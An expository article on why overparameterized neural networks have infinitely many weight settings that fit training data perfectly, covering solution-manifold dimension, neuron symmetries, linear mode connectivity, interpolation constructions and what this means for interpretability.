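# Why overparameterized neural networks have infinitely many perfect fits, and whether good prediction implies interpretable structure

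## What it means for a network to fit its training data perfectly

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the desired output, such as the label "frog". Many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than their examples can determine. Such a network usually has infinitely many weight settings that reproduce every training example exactly. The examples don't rule out any of these settings, and this is called underdetermination. It affects prediction because the settings can give different answers on new inputs. It also makes a trained network harder to explain, because two settings can reach the same answers in different ways.

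### A small network and its training

In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) build networks out of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds another adjustable number called the bias (which people usually count among the weights), and passes the total through a fixed activation function. The most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer. In a feed-forward network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

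*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that without a bend like the one in the ReLU, a network's layers would collapse into one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. If such a network took a single number as input, its graph would be a straight line, however many layers it had. With ReLU, the graph is a line with kinks in it.

Two hidden neurons are enough to show how this works. Take one input x and one output:

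f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

This network has seven adjustable numbers. When w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and the other three are zero, it computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The first neuron is active for positive inputs and the second for negative inputs, and the network adds their outputs.

Training a neural network starts with random weights, called the initialization, and a training set of examples. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the target; the squared loss, for instance, grows with the square of the difference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, takes a small random batch of examples and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on that batch. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch.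 Petersen and Zech warn that SGD is not guaranteed in general to reach the lowest possible loss. Practitioners nonetheless often train deep networks to zero training error, as Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk note in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), a survey of the theory of overparameterized learning.

Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples the experimenters held back from training, and it is the figure users care about. A network that does much worse on new data than on its training data has overfitted. Much of the research uses two collections of small images. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) provides 50,000 training and 10,000 test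 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes including frogs, ships and trucks.

### Exact numbers and right labels

An interpolating solution, or perfect fit, is a setting of the weights that makes the network reproduce every training target. How strict this requirement is depends on the kind of target.

In regression, where each target is a number, a network fits its training data perfectly when f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i, which makes the squared loss zero. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) formally defines the solution set as the set of parameters with zero loss on each training example. Suppose the two-neuron network has to output 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. That gives two equations in seven unknowns. The absolute-value setting satisfies both equations, and so does the setting with a₁ = a₂ = 0 and c = 1, which outputs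 1 for every input. At x = 3, the first setting outputs 3 and the second outputs 1.

Networks of more realistic size can also have more weights than equations to satisfy. The MNIST results collected by LeCun and colleagues include a network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons, which misread 1.6 percent of the test digits. A fully connected network of that shape, with ten outputs, has 636,010 weights. Requiring it to output 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine on each of the 60,000 training images gives 600,000 equations. Having more weights than equations does not by itself prove that a solution exists, because a ReLU network's outputs do not depend linearly on its weights. Dar and colleagues describe the simpler linear case, in which a model with more weights than examples has infinitely many exact fits, provided it can reach the targets at all.

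In classification, the target is a label. The network outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score, so a perfect fit only requires the correct class to score highest on every training example. For an image of a 3, a score of 0.40 for "3" is enough if no other digit scores above 0.39, and so is a score of 900 if the runner-up scores 12. Matching targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others guarantees correct labels, but a network can label every training image correctly without matching any of those targets.

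Classification is therefore a weaker requirement than regression, and more solutions satisfy it. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues write in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) that infinitely many solutions interpolate the data in overparameterized models, and "even more" separate discrete labels. This is because an exact regression fit has to satisfy equations, while correct classification only has to satisfy inequalities. If the correct class scores strictly highest on every training image, any small enough change to the weights keeps it highest. Most changes to the weights of an exact regression fit spoil it, since only changes along the surface of solutions preserve it.

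The usual loss for classifiers never reaches zero at finite weights, even when every training label is right. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which shrinks as the output moves further to the correct side. For a positive example, outputs of 0.1 and 5 both give the right label, but the loss is about 0.64 for the first and about 0.007 for the second. Dar and colleagues therefore treat driving this loss towards zero as a stronger condition, in general, than getting all the training labels right. Readers of the experimental papers have to check whether a result supports "100 percent training accuracy" or "near-zero training loss".

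The distinction also applies to new data. Muthukumar and colleagues analysed a linear model with random Gaussian features and found regimes in which the smallest-norm interpolating solution predicts the class of new inputs well but their numerical values badly. Interpolation in these regimes shrinks the signal, which makes the predicted values too small but can leave their signs correct. They also found that, with enough overparameterization, the classifier that keeps the training points as far as possible from its decision boundary fits the labels +1 and −1 exactly, although its definition requires only that each point be on the correct side of the boundary by a margin.

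### Weights, function and internal mechanism

Two perfect fits can differ in how they are written down, how they compute their answers, and what they predict for new inputs. For example, four pupils convert 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and all write 32, 50, 68 and 86. Anna multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Ben does the same but lays out his working differently. Clara doubles each number, subtracts a tenth of the result and adds 32. David has memorized the four answers, and for any other temperature he gives the answer for the nearest one he knows. For 24 degrees, Anna, Ben and Clara all answer 75.2, while David answers 68 because the nearest temperature he knows is 20.

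Ben's paper differs from Anna's only in notation, which corresponds to a difference in the weights. David answers questions outside the worksheet differently from Anna, which corresponds to a difference in the function, meaning the whole input-output behaviour. Clara always gives the same answers as Anna but reaches them by different steps, which corresponds to a difference in internal mechanism.

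The two-neuron network allows all three:

- **Weights.** Double w₁ and halve a₁ in the absolute-value setting. The first term becomes ½·ReLU(2x), which equals ReLU(x) for every x. The weights have changed, while the outputs and the division of labour between the neurons have stayed the same.
- **Function.** The absolute value and the constant 1 agree on both training examples and disagree at every input other than −1 and 1.
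- **Internal mechanism.** The setting ReLU(10 − x) + 2·ReLU(x) − 10 also gives the absolute value of x for every input from −10 to 10. At x = 3 it computes 7 + 6 − 10, and at x = −3 it computes 13 + 0 − 10. It does not split the work by sign. One neuron produces a falling line across the whole range and the other corrects it for positive inputs.

More data would rule out the constant function in this toy case, but a richer model would allow other perfect fits. Dar and colleagues work through a model that adds up cosine waves. With 12 evenly spaced training points between 0 and 1 and 48 available waves, cos(2πx) and −cos(22πx) take identical values at all 12 points. At x = 0, which is not one of the points, the first is 1 and the second is −1. Four single waves fit these data exactly, as does any weighted mixture of them whose weights sum to one.

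Networks that differ at one level need not differ at the next. Petersen and Zech remark that different weights, and even different architectures, typically yield the same function, so a function does not determine a unique set of weights. For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that the hidden layer's activity can change while the output stays fixed, and that the same hidden activity can support different functions. Two networks with the same architecture that compute different functions must, however, have different weights. We can conclude little about explanation from the fact that infinitely many weight settings fit the data. All of them might be like Ben, using one method in different notations, or some might be like Clara and David.

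### What counts as interpretable structure

In one sense, every network can be explained by listing each multiplication and addition it performs on a given input, which proves that this input leads to this output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such a list the "straightforward explanation" and argues that it is usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. If such a list were enough to show interpretable structure, the claim that networks have it would be trivially true of all of them.

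Mechanistic interpretability studies the inner workings of trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the picture of a network whose weights implement an algorithm, with different parts responsible for different steps. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field's goal as translating the network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a stricter definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, which requires an explanation to refer to real entities inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions.

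In the working sense these definitions support, interpretable structure consists of intermediate steps that a person can state and an experimenter can test by intervening on the network. Intervening means changing an internal signal, such as the output of a hidden neuron, and observing the effect on the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this procedure as causal testing. The two-neuron network shows why it is needed. Suppose someone explains the network by saying that "one neuron handles positive inputs, the other handles negative inputs, and the output adds them". If this is correct, one of the two neurons can be forced to zero without changing the output at x = 3. In the first absolute-value network, the output remains 3 when ReLU(−x) is forced to zero. In the second, forcing either neuron to zero changes the output, to −4 in one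 case and −3 in the other. The explanation is therefore true only of the first network, which comparing the networks' outputs between −10 and 10 could not have revealed.

The phrase "a person can state" covers more than sentences, since researchers also accept plots of a network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the possibility that some meaningful internal computations have no faithful description in natural language. The steps a network runs through could then be orderly and repeatable, and so count as structure, even if no one can read them. Comparing mechanisms also doesn't always require describing them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to judge whether two models implement the same high-level algorithm without first spelling it out.

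Good prediction on new inputs is a property of the function a network computes, while interpretable structure is a property of the mechanism that computes it. The question is whether good prediction guarantees interpretable structure. Infinitely many weight settings may fit the training data, and many of those may also predict well. Perhaps every setting that predicts well must contain steps that a person can state and an experimenter can confirm, because nothing else would carry over to new inputs. Or perhaps a network can predict just as well without such steps, or with steps that several incompatible explanations describe equally well. The evidence includes networks that fit random labels and "winning tickets", which are sparse subnetworks that train as well as the whole network. How each piece of evidence bears on the question depends on whether it concerns the weights, the function or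 the mechanism.

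## Why the weights that fit perfectly form a continuous surface

The product model, f(x) = abx, shows how different weights can fit the same data perfectly. Suppose the only training example requires an output of 6 at x = 1. The model fits this example whenever ab = 6, so the pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (2.5, 2.4) all work. On a graph of b against a, the solutions form a hyperbola. If a changes slightly, a small change to b restores the fit. Every point on the hyperbola gives the same function, f(x) = 6x, so they all make the same predictions.

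The quadratic model, f(x) = ux + vx², also has two weights. If it has to output 2 at x = 1, every pair (u, v) with u + v = 2 fits, and these pairs form a straight line. Here, different pairs give different functions. At x = 2, (2, 0) gives 4, (1, 1) gives 6 and (0, 2) gives 8.

A second training example that requires an output of y at x = 2 affects the two models differently. In the quadratic model, exactly one point on the line fits it, where v = (y − 4)/2. In the product model, every point on the hyperbola fits it if y is 12, and no point does otherwise. No amount of data could favour (1, 6) over (2, 3), because both pairs have the same product and so give the same output for every input.

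### Counting equations

Suppose a network has p weights and k outputs, and its training set has n examples. An exact fit must satisfy one equation for each output on each example, or kn equations in total. Each equation typically removes one dimension from the space of weight settings, just as one equation in three unknowns typically leaves a surface and two leave a curve. That leaves p − kn dimensions. Both small models have two weights and one equation, so their solutions have 2 − 1 = 1 dimension and form a curve or a line.

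This reasoning is exact for independent linear equations, but a network's outputs depend on its weights in a nonlinear way. The implicit function theorem extends the reasoning to weights close to a given solution. Near that solution, the outputs change almost in proportion to small changes in the weights, so the kn equations behave like linear ones. If none of those linear equations is a combination of the others, then kn of the weights are smooth functions of the remaining p − kn. The remaining weights can therefore change slightly in any direction, and adjusting the other kn keeps the fit perfect. In the product model, a can change freely as long as b is set to 6/a.

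The absolute-value network had to satisfy two equations in seven unknowns, so the perfect fits near it form a five-dimensional surface. One way to move along this surface is to lower both biases b₁ and b₂ by some amount t between 0 and 1 and raise the constant c by t. The outputs at −1 and 1 stay at 1, but the output at 0 rises from 0 to t, so the function changes. Another way is to increase w₁ and shrink a₁ by the same factor, which leaves the function unchanged.

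*The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves a theorem that extends this local count to the whole solution set. The theorem applies when the outputs vary smoothly with the weights and there are more weights (p) than equations (kn). For generic data, the set of weight settings with zero squared loss is then either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − kn. Such a surface, called a manifold, can have any dimension and looks flat under enough magnification.

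The proof considers the map from each weight setting to its list of kn errors. The perfect fits are the settings whose errors are all zero. The implicit function theorem applies at every perfect fit where the linearized equations are independent. Sard's theorem, a result about smooth maps, shows that the settings where they are dependent produce a set of error lists with zero volume. If the list of zeros belongs to that set, an arbitrarily small change to the training targets makes the equations independent at every perfect fit.

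A network with 1,649,402 weights and ten outputs, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, must satisfy 500,000 equations to fit the data exactly. If an exact fit exists, the solution set generically has 1,149,402 dimensions. For the MNIST network with 800 hidden neurons, the same count gives only 36,010 dimensions.

Cooper also showed that, at a typical perfect fit, the loss curves upward in as many directions as there are equations and is flat, to second order, in all the others. This agrees with experiments Cooper cites, in which the loss around trained networks had almost no curvature in most directions.

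### What "generic" and "empty" mean

The model f(x) = (a² + b²)x illustrates the theorem's two qualifications. If the output at x = 1 has to be 4, the solutions form a circle of radius 2. If it has to be −4, there are no solutions, because a sum of squares cannot be negative. If it has to be 0, the only solution is the point a = b = 0, rather than the curve expected from two weights and one equation. But 0 is an exceptional target, since any slightly larger target gives a circle and any slightly smaller one has no solutions.

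The word "generic" excludes cases like the target of 0. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for all training data outside a set of zero volume, and that set may depend on the network. So the theorem holds for almost every dataset, but we can't use it to confirm that a particular dataset isn't an exception. Datasets with targets of exactly 0 and 1, which people often use for class labels, could in principle be among the exceptions.

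Having more weights than equations does not guarantee that the equations have a solution. If two identical images have different targets, no network can fit both, however many weights it has. Proving that a perfect fit exists requires a separate argument that depends on the architecture. Cooper gives one for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

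The theorem also assumes a smooth activation function, but ReLU has a corner at zero. Cooper points out that a ReLU with a rounded corner satisfies this assumption. For the ordinary ReLU, the local argument still works at any solution where no neuron's total input is exactly zero on a training example. Small enough changes to the weights then keep every neuron on the same side of its corner, so the outputs vary smoothly with the weights.

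### Correct labels and cross-entropy

The count p − kn applies to exact numerical targets. Correct classification imposes strict inequalities, which don't remove dimensions. Suppose the quadratic model only has to give a positive output at x = 1. Any pair with u + v > 0 works, and these pairs fill half of the plane rather than a line. Similarly, the weight settings that label every training example correctly fill regions of weight space that have all its dimensions, which number 1,649,402 for the CIFAR-10 network.

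Cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to many classes, breaks the picture in another way. If the network gives class j a score sⱼ and the correct class is y, the loss on that example is

−log( exp(s_y) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

Like the logistic loss, the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero at finite weights. If the data are separable, some setting of the weights labels every training example correctly. Doubling the final layer's weights and biases in that setting doubles every score, and so doubles the correct class's lead over each of the others. This lowers the loss, and repeated doubling drives it toward zero, so no finite setting reaches a minimum.

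Cooper's theorem covers losses built from a power of the error, such as the squared loss. Cross-entropy has no exact minima for the theorem to describe, but the region where it is below some small threshold again has all p dimensions. Experiments on trained classifiers explore regions like this.

### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Many of the solutions compute the same function with different weights. The most familiar cause is permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, or about 10^1,166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates the number at about 10^3,498 for a network with three such layers and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Because these numbers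 are finite, permuting a solution produces only separate points, not a continuous surface.

Rescaling, by contrast, is continuous. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's output. Each hidden neuron therefore contributes one dimension to the surface of perfect fits. The MNIST network has 800 hidden neurons, so rescaling accounts for 800 of the surface's 36,010 dimensions.

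The inputs also leave some weights free. The digits in MNIST sit near the middle of the image, and the corner pixels are blank in every training example. A weight attached to one of these pixels always multiplies zero, so it can take any value without affecting the fit. Each such pixel frees 800 weights in the MNIST network. But those weights would affect the output for a new image with ink in the corner, so two networks that fit the training data equally well could give different answers for it.

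Spare neurons add still more freedom. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so any amount can move from one to the other. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) uses these two facts to show how isolated solutions become connected.

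Suppose the smallest network that fits some data has three hidden neurons and can fit it in only one way, apart from the order of the neurons. It then has 3! = 6 perfect fits, which are isolated points. Now add a fourth neuron with an outgoing weight of zero. Because this neuron contributes nothing to the output, its incoming weights can change gradually until they match those of neuron 1. Neuron 1's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the new neuron while the sum of the two stays fixed. Neuron 1 now contributes nothing and can take over the role of neuron 2 in the same way. Repeating these steps can put the neurons in any order. For three neurons plus one, Şimşek and colleagues count 60 flat pieces of perfect fits, all connected. In deeper networks, one extra neuron in each hidden layer is enough to connect the perfect fits.

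The network computes the same function at every point on these paths. Şimşek and colleagues also proved that, for certain smooth activation functions and data covering the entire input space, there are no other perfect fits. In one experiment, they generated the targets with a four-neuron "teacher" network and trained 50 "student" networks with ten hidden neurons each. All 50 reached a loss below 10^−16. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group whose outgoing weights cancelled out.

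Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, found the same change in a network that sums the outputs of its ReLU neurons. They used a teacher network to generate the targets and averaged the loss over Gaussian inputs. When the student network has m neurons, as many as the teacher, there are exactly m! isolated perfect fits, and the loss forms a bowl around each one. With one more neuron there is a continuum of perfect fits, because two student neurons can together produce the output of one teacher neuron, split in any proportion, such as 30 and 70 percent. With any number of extra neurons, the loss is no longer convex in any neighbourhood of a perfect fit at which the loss is differentiable.

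In both studies the student has to match the teacher on every possible input, so all the perfect fits compute the same function, even though their weights form a continuous surface. When the training set is finite, the perfect fits usually include different functions too, as they do in the quadratic model, but you can't tell from the dimension of the surface how much of the freedom in the weights changes the function.

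### Paths between trained networks

The solution set can also come in separate pieces. In the product model, the hyperbola ab = 6 has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Any path from (2, 3) to (−2, −3) must pass through a = 0, where the output is zero and the fit fails. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, notes that the surface of perfect fits may also be disconnected, and that existing proofs of connectedness rely on strong assumptions, such as layers wider than the number of training examples.

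Reordering neurons can connect perfect fits that lie on separate pieces. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for linear networks, which have no activation function, when their weight matrices are square and invertible. The determinant of such a matrix is positive if the matrix preserves orientation and negative if it reverses it. It cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix stops being invertible, so solutions with opposite signs are separate, like the two branches of the hyperbola. Swapping two neurons flips the sign, so when each hidden layer has at least two neurons, any perfect fit can be connected to any other after a suitable reordering.

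For practical networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found low-loss paths between separately trained networks, showing that solutions that had looked like isolated valleys were connected. Garipov and colleagues trained the path itself and showed that two straight segments joined at a bend were often a good enough approximation. Draxler and colleagues found paths along which both the training loss and the test loss stayed almost flat. Crisostomi (2026) summarizes both results in *Model Merging*, a thesis on combining trained networks.

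Garipov and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several networks taken from such a path. According to Crisostomi, the averaged predictions were as good as those of an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Averaging identical predictions would not have improved them, so the networks on the path must have made different predictions on at least some inputs.

A stricter test asks whether the straight line between two networks stays at low loss. Frankle and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2020, as part of a study of how the randomness of SGD affects the result of training. If θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights and L is the loss, the loss barrier is

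max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Here λ is the share of network B in the mixture, and the formula compares the loss of the worst mixture with the average loss of the two endpoints. A barrier near zero means that the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that a straight low-loss path joins them.

The barrier depends on how the weights are arranged and is a poor guide to whether the two functions agree. In the product model, (1, 6) and (6, 1) compute the same function, but their midpoint (3.5, 3.5) outputs 12.25 at x = 1, where the target is 6, giving a squared error of about 39. In the quadratic model, (2, 0) and (0, 2) compute different functions, yet every point on the line between them fits the data perfectly.

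### Matching the neurons of two networks

Permuting neurons is enough to create a barrier. If the two neurons in the absolute-value network swap places, the network still computes |x|. But averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy gives w₁ = w₂ = 0, and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. Restoring the copy's original neuron order before averaging removes the barrier.

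In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that much the same is true of trained networks. *REPAIR* (2022) gives a formal version of the conjecture, in which sufficiently wide networks trained by SGD on the same task can, with high probability, have their neurons reordered so that the barrier between any two of the networks is close to zero. If so, most of the apparent variety among SGD solutions would come from the order of the neurons.

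Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find a suitable order for the neurons. The first records how strongly each neuron responds to the training examples and pairs the neurons whose responses are most alike. Within a layer this is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, which computers solve quickly. The second compares the weights directly and needs no data. This problem is much harder to solve exactly, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the method improves the matching one layer at a time. The third learns the order by trying to reduce the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It works best but requires far more computation.

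These methods reduced the barrier to zero between two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, matching lowered the barrier but didn't remove it. Simple fully connected networks were hard to connect at initialization, even after matching, and the straight low-loss path emerged gradually during training.

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed good solutions that can't be matched in this way, because no reordering connects them by a straight low-loss path. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which is only about networks that SGD finds. But it means that successful matching depends partly on the training method's implicit bias and is not a general property of perfect fits.

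Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that the zero-barrier result held only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard version, with a particular form of normalization. In their own experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, barriers remained large after matching at both the standard width and double width. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) also reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks after matching, and evidence that SGD with large steps reaches "a genuinely diverse set of solutions".

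Part of the remaining barrier comes from the averaging itself. When two neurons match only roughly, averaging them tends to produce a weaker signal that varies less across inputs. *REPAIR* rescales the signals inside the merged network to restore their mean and spread to the levels in the original networks. Crisostomi reports that this greatly improves the merged network. Some of the barriers measured after matching therefore make the networks look more different than they are.

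Matching also works better for pairs of networks than for groups. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supports only a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair has its own suitable reordering. In the stronger form, a single reordering of each network connects it to all the others at once. The paper gives some early evidence for the stronger form, finding that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. Crisostomi uses three networks matched in a circle to illustrate the problem. Reordering A to match B, then C, then the original A does not restore A's original order. The reordered network computes the same function but lies in a different low-loss region. Crisostomi's method avoids this by matching every network to one shared ordering.

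More recent work has found straight low-loss paths in other architectures. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports them, after reordering, in networks that divide their work among several subnetworks called experts. Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with first demonstrating them in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. That result relied on a wider class of symmetries that includes permutations.

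Exact symmetries also don't account for all of the redundancy. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks designed so that neurons are not interchangeable, for instance because some of their incoming weights are permanently fixed at random values. Swapping two neurons in such a network would generally change its function. Large families of nearly equivalent solutions can still survive, because real inputs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. If a neuron doesn't receive one pixel, that pixel's brightness may be predictable from neighbouring pixels, so the neuron can compute nearly the same output as one that does receive it. Separate training runs give the same roles to the same neurons only when some assignments require much larger weights than others.

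Two matched networks could still differ even if the barrier between them were zero. Kiss and colleagues matched 50 pairs of networks at 16 times the standard width. Mixing 10 percent of one network's weights into the other raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, while moving the same distance in a random direction changed it by only −0.002 points on average. Mixing identical networks would have changed nothing, so the matched networks still had different weights after the reordering, and the predictions changed along the line between them.

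## How wide a network must be for a perfect fit to exist

The count p − kn gives the dimension of the solution set only if some setting of the weights fits the data. Proofs that such a setting exists usually construct it, and the simplest constructions use one hidden neuron for each training example.

### One neuron for each example

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and 2n + d weights can fit any targets on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The network computes

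c(x) = w₁·ReLU(⟨a, x⟩ − b₁) + … + wₙ·ReLU(⟨a, x⟩ − bₙ)

Here ⟨a, x⟩ is the sum of each input coordinate times the matching entry of a. The list a has d entries, and there are n thresholds b and n output weights w.

The first step is to choose a so that ⟨a, x⟩ is different for every point x, which places the points at separate positions on a line. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a = (1, 1) fails because it sends the last two to the same position. Choosing a = (1, 2) works because it sends the three points to 0, 1 and 2. Two points share a position only when a is perpendicular to the difference between them. Since there are finitely many pairs of points, almost every a keeps all the points separate.

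Next, we number the points in the order of their positions x₁, …, xₙ on the line and place one threshold just before each, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The first point then activates only the first neuron, the second point activates the first two, and so on. The target of the first point therefore fixes w₁. With w₁ known, the target of the second point fixes w₂, and the rest follow one at a time. The n equations form a triangular system with the positive numbers xᵢ − bᵢ on the diagonal, so it has exactly one solution whatever the targets are.

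Take the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and set a = 1. With thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the equations are

- 0.5w₁ = 1
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1

and the output weights come out as 2, −6 and 10. With thresholds 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6, they are 2.5, −8.75 and 18.125. Both networks fit the three labels exactly, but at input 4 the first predicts 7 and the second predicts 12.875. Thresholds of 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9 also work. They give output weights of 10, −110 and 1,010 and a prediction of 911. As the gap between each threshold and its point shrinks from 1 towards 0, the prediction at 4 takes every value above 2.

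This network has seven weights and three equations to satisfy, so its perfect fits should form a four-dimensional surface. In the construction, one of these dimensions is the familiar rescaling, and the other three are the positions of the thresholds. Each threshold puts a kink in the graph, so three of the four dimensions change what the network predicts on inputs outside the training data.

The theorem also shows that a perfect fit to the training data does not determine a network's predictions on new data, because n can include the test examples. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. If no two images are identical and the label is a single number from 0 to 9, 123,072 weights are enough for a network to label all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly. With different output weights, the same network labels all 60,000 images correctly.

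Neither of these networks would contain a meaningful method for recognizing frogs. Each one reduces an image to a single number, ⟨a, x⟩, and looks up a label by that number's position on a line, like David, the pupil who memorized the worksheet. A lookup table is enough to prove the theorem because the theorem is about what weights can express.

The construction needs 60,000 hidden neurons for MNIST, so it does not establish whether the MNIST network with 800 hidden neurons could fit arbitrary targets. Zhang and colleagues also show how to make the network narrower by adding layers. They cut the line into blocks, use one layer to fit the points in each block, and add small subnetworks that detect which block an input falls in and select the matching output. A network with k layers then needs only on the order of n/k neurons per layer, and its total number of weights remains proportional to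 n + d.

### Other activation functions

ReLU makes the equations triangular, which is convenient, but a perfect fit doesn't require it. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (Constantinescu and Popescu, 2024) proves that feed-forward networks can fit any targets exactly on distinct inputs with almost any activation function that isn't affine (a straight line). One hidden layer with at least n neurons is enough unless the activation function is a polynomial of low degree.

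Their proof also begins by projecting the inputs to distinct positions t₁, …, tₙ on a line. The construction could fail only if there were coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, for which

c₁σ(at₁ − b) + … + cₙσ(atₙ − b) = 0

for every a and b, where σ is the activation function. Differentiating this k times with respect to a, and then setting a = 0, gives c₁t₁ᵏ + … + cₙtₙᵏ = 0, as long as the k-th derivative of σ is nonzero somewhere. If this is true for every k from 0 to n − 1, then the sum of cᵢq(tᵢ) is zero for every polynomial q of degree n − 1 or less. One such polynomial equals 1 at t₁ and 0 at all the other positions, so c₁ = 0. The same argument removes every other coefficient, which contradicts the assumption.

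The argument fails if the activation function is a polynomial of degree n − 2 or less, because its higher derivatives vanish. For example, if the activation function squares its input, a network with one input and one hidden layer can produce only parabolas, and four arbitrary points don't generally lie on one. Adding layers solves this problem. Two hidden layers give polynomials of degree 4, which can pass through any five points, and further layers raise the degree as far as necessary.

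For networks with smooth activation functions, this result shows that the solution set isn't empty, which Cooper's theorem does not establish. The set is therefore a smooth surface of the predicted dimension for almost all data. Constantinescu and Popescu also describe a way to find a point on this surface: draw the hidden layer's incoming weights at random and train only the output weights, which is an ordinary linear regression. This method needs somewhat more neurons, on the order of n log n.

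### Independent features in convolutional networks

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, over the image. Each filter produces one neuron for every patch it covers, and all these neurons share the filter's weights. A 3-by-3 filter has 26 × 26 = 676 positions on an MNIST image, so 89 such filters produce 60,164 neurons but have only 801 weights, not counting biases.

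Nguyen and Hein (2018), in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, which they first posted in October 2017, worked out when such networks can fit any targets. They make two assumptions:

- **Data.** No patch of one training image is identical to any patch of another. MNIST violates this, because its images have blank corners. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to every image repairs the problem.
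- **Activation function.** It is continuous and not constant, and it takes one of two shapes. Either it levels off on both sides, at zero on at least one of them, or it shrinks exponentially on the left and grows no faster than a straight line on the right. ReLU qualifies, and so do the S-shaped sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and softplus, a version of ReLU with a rounded corner.

A layer's feature vector for a training image is the list of its neurons' outputs. The feature vectors of N training images are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least N neurons. Nguyen and Hein's Theorem 3.4 states that if a layer has at least N neurons, and that layer and the first layer are each convolutional or fully connected, then some setting of the weights makes the wide layer's feature vectors independent.

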